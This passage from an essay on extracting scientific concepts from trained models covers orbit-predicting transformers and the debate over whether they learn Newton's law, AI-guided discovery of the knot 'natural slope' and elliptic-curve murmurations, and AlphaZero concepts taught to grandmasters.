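Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. The first includes it, but apart from the oscillation of its sine terms, the force it gives grows with distance and shrinks as the sun gets heavier, both the opposite of how gravity works. The second is nearly constant. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, and if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula varies by less than one part in 100,000 over that range.

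Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which slightly overstates the result, because all five samples are random draws from the same pool of predictions by a single network. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits these predictions well, so the search picks a different poor one each time. That is still good evidence that the network's forces do not follow a simple law.

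The search itself could find the right answer. As a control, the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar cases with known forces. PySR recovered Newton's law from these estimates in all five samples.

This control had an advantage over the network because it was given the planet's mass. The network could not infer this mass from the positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both bodies visibly move and the masses can be inferred from their motions. This time the search returned m₁/eʳ, which is closer to the true law because the force rises with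 one mass and falls with distance. It is still wrong, so the missing mass cannot be the whole explanation.

### The inductive-bias probe

Predicting forces tests only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also wanted a general test of whether a network organises its inputs the way a theory does. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples one way rather than another. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise based on the masses, positions and velocities that make up the system's state.

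MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the simplest version with a frog on a row of lily pads. As the frog moves, it calls out "left", "right" or "stay". The pad it is on is the state, and many different strings of calls lead to the same pad. Suppose there are five pads, and a network has learned to predict the calls. The researchers label each pad 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 strings, each paired with the label of the pad where it ends. They repeat this 100 times, with new labels and a fresh copy each time. Then they give all the copies new strings.

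If the network tracks the pad, a copy should give the same answer for two strings that end on the same pad. Across many copies, it should also give different answers for strings that end on different pads. Every call the transformer had predicted was legal, but it scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

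For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the state. The researchers compared copies of the network with a model that used the true state. The copies' predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

A network can predict well despite this failure because it needs to learn only what its task requires. In the board game Othello, a network that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, which is enough for predicting legal moves. Similarly, in the orbit task, the researchers left out the planets' pull on one another and generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation. Every orbit was therefore an exact ellipse, and nothing in the training data favoured computing a force over continuing the ellipse.

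A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. On Othello, the trained transformer did no better on the probe than an untrained one. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to judge which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent.

### Reply one: the training set-up decides

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa and colleagues set up the training. One problem is that the network begins with an unrelated list of numbers for each of the 7,000 symbols, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the original network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. Calculating the force requires an accurate distance, which in turn requires accurate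 positions. However, this measurement covers only the network's first step. Later layers could correct the positions, and the accurate predictions suggest that they did.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the positions during training, which taught the networks to correct for errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. This mattered most, for a reason that follows from Newton's mechanics. If the time step Δt is short,

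next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Without the last term, the planet would repeat its previous step in a straight line. A network that receives only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, which gravity determines, whereas one that receives a hundred can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue it.

The researchers used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity inside the networks. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

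| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for extracting the deeper law.

These results show that the training set-up affects what a network represents, but the labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" slightly oversimplify the difference. An R² of 0.9 is still high, so each network holds a fair amount of the other's information. Every orbit in these data also had the same central mass, so the experiment cannot show whether a network learned how the force depends on mass. And a probe shows only that a quantity is present, not that the network uses it. Editing the quantity inside the network would help test this. *World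 Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports such an edit in a network trained on taxi routes. After the internal feature for the taxi's location was changed, the network chose the move that was correct from the new location in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random edits. The equivalent here would be to increase the network's internal value for the force and see whether the predicted orbit bends more sharply.

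### Reply two: the test damaged the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning erased information in the original network. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its activations. On 50 new test sets, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Information about speed and distance was also harder to extract from the network after fine-tuning. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass.

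That explanation fits the solar-system version of the original test, which had only one sun. It fits the five strange formulas less well, because they came from a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems whose suns had between half and five times the mass of ours.

Internò and colleagues also describe their probe as recovering Newton's law, which overstates the result. Their best formula is 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and neither mass appears as a factor. A simpler formula on their list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. The unchanged network probably did contain a lot of information about the force, but that is a weaker claim than saying it contained the law.

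Their warning about fine-tuning is sound, and it applies to positive results as well as negative ones. In a simulation of an exploding star, where the network predicted badly, a linear probe found almost no trace of the star's internal energy (a correlation of about 0.2). After full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71, because the network had learned to predict the energy during the fine-tuning itself.

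The two groups are partly measuring different things. Internò and colleagues examine what information a network contains, while Vafa and colleagues test whether it relies on that information for a new task. A network can contain information about the force without using it for that task.

### How far the result reaches

The original result comes from one kind of network, trained on one narrow task and tested in a way that altered it. It shows that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly while getting the forces badly wrong, but not that prediction in general fails to produce laws. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier graph network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, that recovered gravity from orbits. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another predictor trained on simulated orbits, whose internal frequencies follow Kepler's law relating an orbit's size to its period. The fitted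 exponent was −1.4991, compared with the true value of −1.5.

Posner and colleagues call the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that researchers cannot simply extract explanatory structure after training and have to encourage it during training. Liu and colleagues found support for encouraging it during training, but they limited the memory to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. If the law were unknown, researchers could not be sure which limit to impose, though they could try several and compare what each network learns.

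The orbits contain enough information to find the law. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports an equation search that recovered the inverse-square law from the motions of 308 asteroids. The law was still the best choice on asteroids left out of the fitting.

### A new law, a patchwork of shortcuts or a faulty extraction

Suppose the sine formula from the first sample had come from a network trained on a phenomenon nobody understood. The formula might be a new law, or it might summarise a set of shortcuts that work on the training data and fail elsewhere, as in single-cell models that learn which genes are active together instead of which ones regulate others. Or the network might have learned something sensible that the extraction distorted.

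For planets, we can rule out a new law by comparing the formula with Newton's. The control shows that the search can work when given the true state. Internò and colleagues read the force from the unchanged network, which shows that fine-tuning accounts for at least part of the failure. All of these checks require already knowing the answer. The inductive-bias probe also requires researchers to propose a state, though they could use it to test a guess.

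Other checks don't require knowing Newton's law. The easiest is to repeat the search on a fresh sample, and the five formulas fail this check immediately.

A more informative check is to compare the formula with the network's outputs and, separately, with new measurements. If the formula reproduces the outputs poorly, it describes the network badly, either because the search failed or because no short description exists. A control on artificial data, like the one Ibata and colleagues ran for galaxies, helps to tell which. If the formula matches the outputs closely but fails on new measurements, the network has learned a shortcut. A formula that passes both comparisons is a serious candidate for a law.

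The new measurements have to come from different conditions. In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) ran equation searches on a simple model of the atmosphere and withheld every correct term. For one type of regular motion, the resulting equations still predicted unseen data perfectly in two of five runs. They also give an example in which gravity and a spring attached to the sun can produce the same motion on a single circular orbit. But if the two forces are equal at one distance, then at twice that distance gravity is a quarter as strong and the spring twice as strong, so the spring pulls eight times as hard as gravity. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI systems that predict what a scene will look like, since different physical systems can look identical until somebody intervenes.

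Gallo and colleagues show how to detect this problem before searching. They multiply each pair of candidate terms together, average the products over the observed states and arrange the averages in a matrix. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is zero, some weighted sum of the terms is zero in every observed state. Adding that sum to an equation doesn't change its fit, so at least two equations fit equally well. On the circular orbit, r and 1/r² are both constant, so each is a multiple of the other and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Data from a planet at another distance would help distinguish the two terms, but more data from the same orbit would not.

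The fit can also show that a model is missing something. *Introducing SINFONIA* (2026) describes a model of inspiralling orbits. Its developers tested it with a hidden force of a kind it could not represent. The model accounted for part of the force, but only with physically impossible constants, and its errors remained well above the expected level. Both problems could be detected without knowing what the force was.

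None of these checks can distinguish a law from a shortcut that works under every condition anyone has tried. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the orbit experiments, Ziming Liu makes the related point that several internal theories can do equally well when a network has only one task, and that more varied tasks would separate them. A network that continues ellipses would pass every test on planets that do not pull on one another. If the simulation included a second heavy planet, the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses, but Newton's law would need only one more force in the sum.

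## Mathematics: a new knot quantity and the murmurations of elliptic curves

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a claim holds in every case, whereas physicists can test a formula only under some conditions. Mathematics is therefore a good place to check whether something people learned from a model is true. In two well-documented cases, one about knots and the other about elliptic curves, researchers found that a model could predict one property of an object from others, and then tried to work out how.

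### Two descriptions of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string. Two loops count as the same knot if someone could pull one into the shape of the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the string moves.

The signature is an algebraic invariant that is always an even whole number. Mathematicians calculate it from a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a bent wire. A matrix records how loops drawn on the surface link with each other, and the signature is the number of its positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. The signature is useful for questions about four dimensions. If the signature is 8, any surface whose edge is the knot needs at least four handles, even if the surface can extend into a fourth dimension.

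Geometric invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The space around each of these knots has only one such geometry, so measurements like its volume depend only on the knot.

Some of the measurements describe a tube around the string. In the hyperbolic geometry the tube's surface is flat, so we can cut it open and unroll it into a parallelogram. One side, the meridian μ, goes once around the string, and the other, the longitude λ, runs once along it. Mathematicians write both sides as complex numbers and lay the longitude along the horizontal axis, so λ is an ordinary length and the real part of μ shows how far the parallelogram leans.

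### From a prediction to a definition

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that the two kinds of invariant were related. They trained a small neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78 per cent of new knots, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and when it was wrong it was off by 2, the smallest possible error.

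They then used attribution to find which measurements mattered. For each measurement, they calculated how strongly a small change would affect the network's error, averaged over the dataset. The three with the largest effects were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network given only these three predicted the signature as well as the original.

The attribution scores did not show how to combine the three numbers. DeepMind (2021) credits that step to Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, whom the scores had guided to the right place. The new quantity is called the natural slope:

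slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

where Re means the real part. Imagine an ant on a ring around the tube. It sets off at right angles to the ring and walks straight ahead until it has followed the whole knot and reached the ring again. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the ant arrives where it started and the slope is zero. Otherwise its route amounts to one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number, which need not be whole, is the slope.

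The slope is close to twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of about −18.6. Twice its signature of −8 is −16. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy, the same as the original network, so the slope accounts for all the predictive power the network got from the geometry. This does not show that the network computed the slope internally, and testing that would require an intervention.

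### A conjecture that fitted the data and was false

Davies and colleagues first conjectured that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Two large datasets supported the conjecture, one of about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and the other of about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. The researchers then tried to disprove it by building about 36,000 more knots from repeatedly twisted strands, and found counterexamples.

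*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why the conjectured relationship between slope, signature and volume fails for some twisted knots. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction, and we add q full twists to them. For large q, the slope falls by about 9q, but twice the signature falls by only about 8q. After a thousand twists, the slope and twice the signature are about a thousand apart, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. With two strands, both quantities fall by about 4q and the gap stays small. The gap grows with twisting only when the number of strands is odd, and a random knot is very unlikely to have three strands twisted together a thousand times.

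The corrected theorem includes another geometric measurement, the injectivity radius. This is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop that cannot shrink to a point, and heavy twisting creates such loops. The theorem says that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The bound is therefore looser for knots like those that refuted the first version. In the data, c has to be at least 0.234, and the researchers conjecture that 0.3 is enough. They also proved a version without the injectivity radius, which corrects the slope for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times. The attribution scores had also helped somewhat here, because the injectivity radius and the short loops were among the next most important inputs.

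The proof also explains why the relation holds. Davies and colleagues construct a surface with the knot as its edge, chosen so that the way the edge winds around the tube matches n, the even number closest to the slope. By an older theorem of Gordon and Litherland, the knot's signature equals n/2 plus the signature of a matrix for that surface. If the surface is simple, the matrix is small and so is its signature, which means that twice the knot's signature has to be close to the slope. The volume and the injectivity radius limit how complicated the surface needs to be.

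The slope is a better candidate for a new quantity, the second grade of novelty, than the sum in the dark-matter formula, because it is useful outside the relation that led to it. Mathematicians often remove a tube around a knot and glue it back differently, and a fraction q/p describes each way of doing this. The result is usually hyperbolic, and the fraction for any exception must lie within 6/p of minus the slope. One well-known knot has a slope of about −18.2, and the fractions for all its exceptions lie between 16 and 20. Other mathematicians had defined similar quantities, but Davies and colleagues found no direct connection between those quantities and the slope.

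### Murmurations

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists want to know which solutions are whole numbers or fractions. A curve with finitely many such solutions has rank 0, while higher ranks describe larger infinite families of them. Nobody has a method proven to find the rank of every curve.

It is much easier to count solutions in clock arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a prime p matters. The count is usually near p, and mathematicians record the difference as

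aₚ = p + 1 − (number of solutions, plus one "at infinity")

For example, y² + y = x³ − x has 16 solutions when p is 11, or 17 with the point at infinity, so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. This curve has rank 1, and its aₚ is negative for most small primes. Mathematicians expected that pattern, because curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions.

In *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, He, Lee and colleagues (2022) described each curve by its aₚ for the first 1,000 primes and trained a classifier to predict the rank. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers into a probability. It separated rank 0 from rank 1 with 96 per cent accuracy. Experts had suggested that an earlier classifier might only be detecting whether the rank was odd or even. But logistic regression also separated rank 0 from rank 2 with 99.6 per cent accuracy, and both ranks are even, so parity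 could not be the whole explanation.

To see what distinguished the curves, the researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers that varies most from curve to curve, without using the ranks. They first applied it to curves with a wide range of conductors, whole numbers that measure a curve's complexity. Most of the weight fell on the numbers for the first hundred or so primes. When they restricted the conductors to between 7,500 and 10,000 and kept only ranks 0 and 1, the weights rose and fell in a smooth, fading wave.

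The researchers then averaged aₚ over all the curves of each rank in that range, separately for each prime. The averages for ranks 0 and 1 formed two waves that mirrored each other and crossed zero at about the same primes as the weights. Oliver, one of the researchers, thought the picture looked like a flock of starlings, which is called a murmuration.

The effect is visible even with a few hundred curves. In a later account, He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, give averages for conductors between 200 and 400, counting curves with identical aₚ as one:

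| Prime p | Average aₚ, even rank | Average aₚ, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.10 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 31 | −0.27 | −1.05 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

At the prime 53, curves of odd rank have fewer solutions on average than curves of even rank, the reverse of the usual expectation. The wave keeps its shape as the conductors grow. If they double, the peaks move to primes about twice as large, so the pattern depends on the ratio of the prime to the conductor.

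Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) describes the luck involved. Lee had asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why the classifiers worked so well. The database happened to list curves by conductor, so Pozdnyakov averaged aₚ over curves with similar conductors. Experts normally rescale aₚ to stop it growing with p. Pozdnyakov did not know to do this, and rescaling would have made the waves much smaller.

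The researchers sent their paper to other mathematicians and half expected to hear that the pattern was already known. Instead, Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed it on more than a billion curves, then asked two leading experts, Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein, to explain it, and neither could. This is much better evidence of novelty than a literature search.

### What mathematicians have proved since

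In *Murmurations*, Zubrilina (2023) proved the first formula for such a wave. It applies to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions that, like elliptic curves, have a sequence of numbers aₚ. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form whose level equals the curve's conductor. Each form has a root number of 1 or −1. For elliptic curves, mathematicians believe the root number is 1 when the rank is even and −1 when it is odd. Multiplying aₚ by the root number turns the two mirrored waves into one.

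For modular forms of the kind that includes elliptic curves, Zubrilina averaged this product over levels between X and 2X that no square number other than 1 divides. When p is less than a quarter of X, the average approaches

6.39 × √y − 11.35 × y, where y = p/X

This rises to about 0.9 when p is 8 per cent of X and then falls. The full formula adds further terms as p grows. A trace formula, which is a different method for adding up aₚ over all the forms of a given level, made the proof possible.

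The formula does not explain the original discovery, because elliptic curves make up a tiny fraction of these forms and their wave has a different shape. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) lists several other families in which researchers have since found murmurations, but it is hard to prove anything about averages over elliptic curves listed by conductor. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (Sawin and Sutherland, 2025) therefore lists the curves by the size of A and B. The wave disappears in this order, but it returns if one first averages each curve's aₚ over primes in a fixed proportion to its conductor.

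Sawin and Sutherland conjectured an exact formula for this wave and proved a related result that replaces primes with whole numbers that have no small prime factors. In *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, Kumar (2026) showed how narrow the averaging range can be in a simpler version that uses all whole numbers. Kumar also reports that nobody has yet proved a murmuration formula for elliptic curves themselves.

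He and colleagues had tried to find a formula in 2022 by fitting curves of the form

average aₚ = A × p^α × sin(B × p^β)

In every range of conductors, β came out close to 0.5. Both Zubrilina's formula and the one that Sawin and Sutherland conjectured contain waves in the square root of the prime divided by the conductor, so the fit got this feature about right. But Zubrilina's formula adds infinitely many such waves, and its graph has sharp corners that a single smooth wave cannot reproduce. The data were enough to find the right variable but not the right law, as with the galaxies.

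### Ordinary statistics, or something a model made possible?

Both discoveries were arguably ordinary exploratory statistics. Principal component analysis and logistic regression are much older than deep learning, and a murmuration is just an average. Experts have remarked that someone could have spotted it in the data available in the 1950s. In the knot case, Davies and colleagues report that scatter plots of pairs of invariants already showed a surprisingly strong correlation between the signature and the real part of μ. The final linear model was also as accurate as the neural network.

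This is mostly right about the techniques, but it understates what the models contributed. A scatter plot can show that the real part of μ matters, but it cannot easily show that two other numbers complete the relation and the remaining measurements add almost nothing. The network's accuracy also gave the mathematicians a target. If the slope had reached only 60 per cent accuracy, they would have known something was missing. They could probably have found the slope without a network, but they would have had less reason to keep looking and no obvious way to tell when to stop.

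The classifier contributed to the discovery of murmurations mainly by raising the question of why its predictions were so good. People had studied these curves for decades without plotting the right average, and Pozdnyakov plotted it because of that question. A more powerful model might have made the pattern harder to find. Pozdnyakov and colleagues report that convolutional networks and attribution methods do detect murmurations, but a known weighted sum of the aₚ dominates their results. Predictions often depend most on something that people already know.

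The best evidence that a trained network was necessary comes from a different result by Davies and colleagues, which a scatter plot seems unlikely to have suggested. Each pair of permutations has an associated polynomial, which they wanted to calculate from a graph that can have hundreds of thousands of nodes. Attribution showed that the parts of the graph that most influenced the network's predictions contained unusually many edges of one kind, even though the network had not been given the labels that distinguish the kinds. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved a formula for the polynomial based on the split.

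### Who formed the concept

In the knot case, the network showed that a relation probably existed, and attribution narrowed the inputs to three numbers. People chose the invariants to compare, defined the slope, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof. The network may have contained something equivalent to the slope, but nobody extracted the definition from it.

The elliptic-curve classifier contained even less of the eventual concept. Its weights sort individual curves, whereas a murmuration is a collective property of thousands of curves. Principal component analysis came closer, because its weights traced the wave without any information about rank. But a person had to choose the narrow range of conductors in which the wave appeared, and another person had to recognise that it was surprising. Sutherland showed that the ratio of the prime to the conductor was the natural variable,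 and Zubrilina supplied the first exact formula.

He and colleagues therefore credit the discovery to AI and people working together. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by one of the discoverers, describes a half-joking test for mathematical discoveries by AI: the AI must make the discovery without human help, people must be able to interpret it, and it must be non-trivial. The essay says murmurations fully meet the third condition, but concludes that no major conjecture from AI has met all three.

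Both cases are better examples of people using a model to find where to form a concept of their own than of researchers extracting a finished concept that only the model had. Using models this way is still valuable, and it may be the more common way for people to learn from them, because a mathematician's definition is already in a form that other mathematicians can use.

### Why a proof is a better check than more data

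The theorem about the slope would still be true even if the network had been badly trained or the attribution scores had been wrong. It depends only on the definitions and the steps of the proof, whether a person or a model wrote them. The dark-matter formula, by contrast, depends on a simulation that may not match the real universe.

Without a proof, even a very large amount of supporting data can mislead. In an old example that He and colleagues give, one goes through the odd primes in order and counts how many leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and how many leave a remainder of 3. The first count does not take the lead until the prime 26,861, so someone who stopped at 26,000 would have thousands of cases supporting the false rule that it never does.

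The knot conjecture failed in a similar way, but that is a weaker reason to doubt murmurations. One strange example could refute the knot conjecture because it covered every knot, whereas murmurations are patterns in averages, which a few strange curves barely affect. The patterns could still change gradually at conductors larger than anyone has computed, but the match across different ranges and the proofs for related families make that unlikely.

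A proof does not show whether the network used the concept or whether the concept was new. It also requires an exact statement, so somebody must first put the concept into words or symbols. If people can only learn a concept from examples, or can locate it in a network but not explain it, they do not yet have a statement to prove.

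## Chess: teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess coaches often teach ideas that they cannot state exactly. They give a student puzzles on one theme, go through the solutions, and see whether the student does better on new puzzles. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used this approach to teach four of the world's best players ideas taken from AlphaZero (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). Because these ideas are not statements that can be proved, the evidence is whether the players improved. A few numbers in the published paper differ from those in the 2023 preprint.

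*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Probes depend on human labels, so Schut and colleagues needed another source of examples for concepts that people lack. They used the moves that AlphaZero's search explored but did not choose.

### Contrasting good lines with worse ones

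AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses those suggestions to explore a tree of moves and replies, then chooses a line of play. The tree also contains many lines that AlphaZero rated lower.

Schut and colleagues take the chosen line and an inferior line from the same position, and record the network's activations after each move. They then look for a direction in the activations that is higher along the chosen line:

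minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the inferior line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most of them at zero, as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder does. As written, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every condition. A working version has to require a minimum gap between the two sides of each condition.

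Suppose the network had only three activations, with values (3, 2, 5) after the chosen line and (1, 2, 4) after an inferior one. Either the first number or the third could be the reason for the choice, since both are higher in the chosen line. If another inferior line gives (1, 2, 6), the third number cannot be the reason by itself. The sparsest vector that fits both comparisons uses only the first number.

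AlphaZero's layers have up to 16,384 activations, so a huge number of vectors would pass any single comparison. The researchers narrow them down by adding comparisons with inferior lines that branch off at later moves. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

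The researchers also chose the starting positions to avoid elementary ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They then kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves. An idea that decides such a position probably appeared late in training.

### Which layers to search

To decide where in the network to look, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, which helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's board positions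 were no more varied than the human ones, since the rank of the raw input was 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans.

The researchers treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and the gap as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The gap is a sensible reason to search those two layers, but it is weak evidence that such concepts exist. It is only about 5 per cent at layer 19, and a direction alone does not count as a concept if concepts must be useful. The network also learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may just represent familiar kinds of position in more detail.

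In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) started with six human concepts from chess textbooks, such as control of the centre and knights on secure advanced squares. They tried to detect these in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Their sparse concept vectors were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent.

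Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly alien. But accuracy on the six human concepts may fall simply because a layer close to the output needs to represent which move to play and can discard the considerations that led to it. The fall doesn't show what has replaced those concepts, though it is consistent with the decision to look for unfamiliar concepts late in the network.

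### Two filters

Most of the vectors the search produces are uninteresting, because they either represent things every player knows or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only the vectors they could teach to a weaker network.

For each vector, they collected prototypes, other positions in which the vector is again higher along AlphaZero's chosen line than along an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. They picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes, so that the student could play chess but had not learned the idea. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate vectors.

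The surviving concepts were quick to learn. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the test positions as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. It also improved more than a control student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than the students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may partly be good chess lessons in general, so a student's progress doesn't clearly show that each set teaches a separate idea. The student also learns from positions and never receives the vector, so passing the filter shows that students can learn something useful from the positions, but not that AlphaZero uses that vector when it chooses a move.

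The other filter is for novelty. The researchers extracted a set of basic directions from the activations for AlphaZero's games, and another set from those for human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector as a weighted sum of k directions from one set or the other:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

The error is the squared distance between the vector and the closest weighted sum. The researchers accepted a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

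This is a reasonable way to avoid arguing about what counts as new, but it relies on the moves grandmasters played, which reflect only part of human knowledge. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with ten minutes left on the clock. The score is also relative, so a vector can fit AlphaZero's games slightly better than human games and still fit the human games well. It would help to know how often a random vector passes.

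### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, different from the other players'. The study had three phases. In the first, the player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, the player tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts to them.

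According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the phases lasted two hours, one hour and two hours, allowing about ten minutes for each test puzzle and five minutes to study each solution. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the reasoning was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
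| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, or 7 of 16 puzzles. The published version lists 15 puzzles but still prints the gain as 6 percentage points. That gain is correct for 16 puzzles, but for 15 it should be 9 points. With samples this small, a difference of one puzzle changes a player's score by several points.

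In one puzzle from the opening, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further, to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The only difference is that Black's pawn now stands on h6, which seems to gain White nothing.

AlphaZero's line continues with exchanges in the centre. Black then moves a knight to g4 and threatens White's queen with a bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual values, White has given up 9 points for 6, and White gets no immediate attack in return. White continues developing pieces, but has the better position because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. If that pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice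 would lose.

Every player knows about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but it is unusual to spend a move provoking a small weakness so that a quiet queen sacrifice works four moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move and later pushes a pawn from in front of its own king, which players learn not to do. The grandmaster called that idea useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

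In one concept that the preprint describes as not learned, AlphaZero gives up pieces or pawns to gain space for the rest. This may have been hard to learn because players are taught the values of the pieces when they start playing and rely on them ever after. The four examples may also have been poor, or the vector may have combined positions with no idea in common. Four test puzzles and one student are too few to tell which explanation is right.

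### How much the scores show

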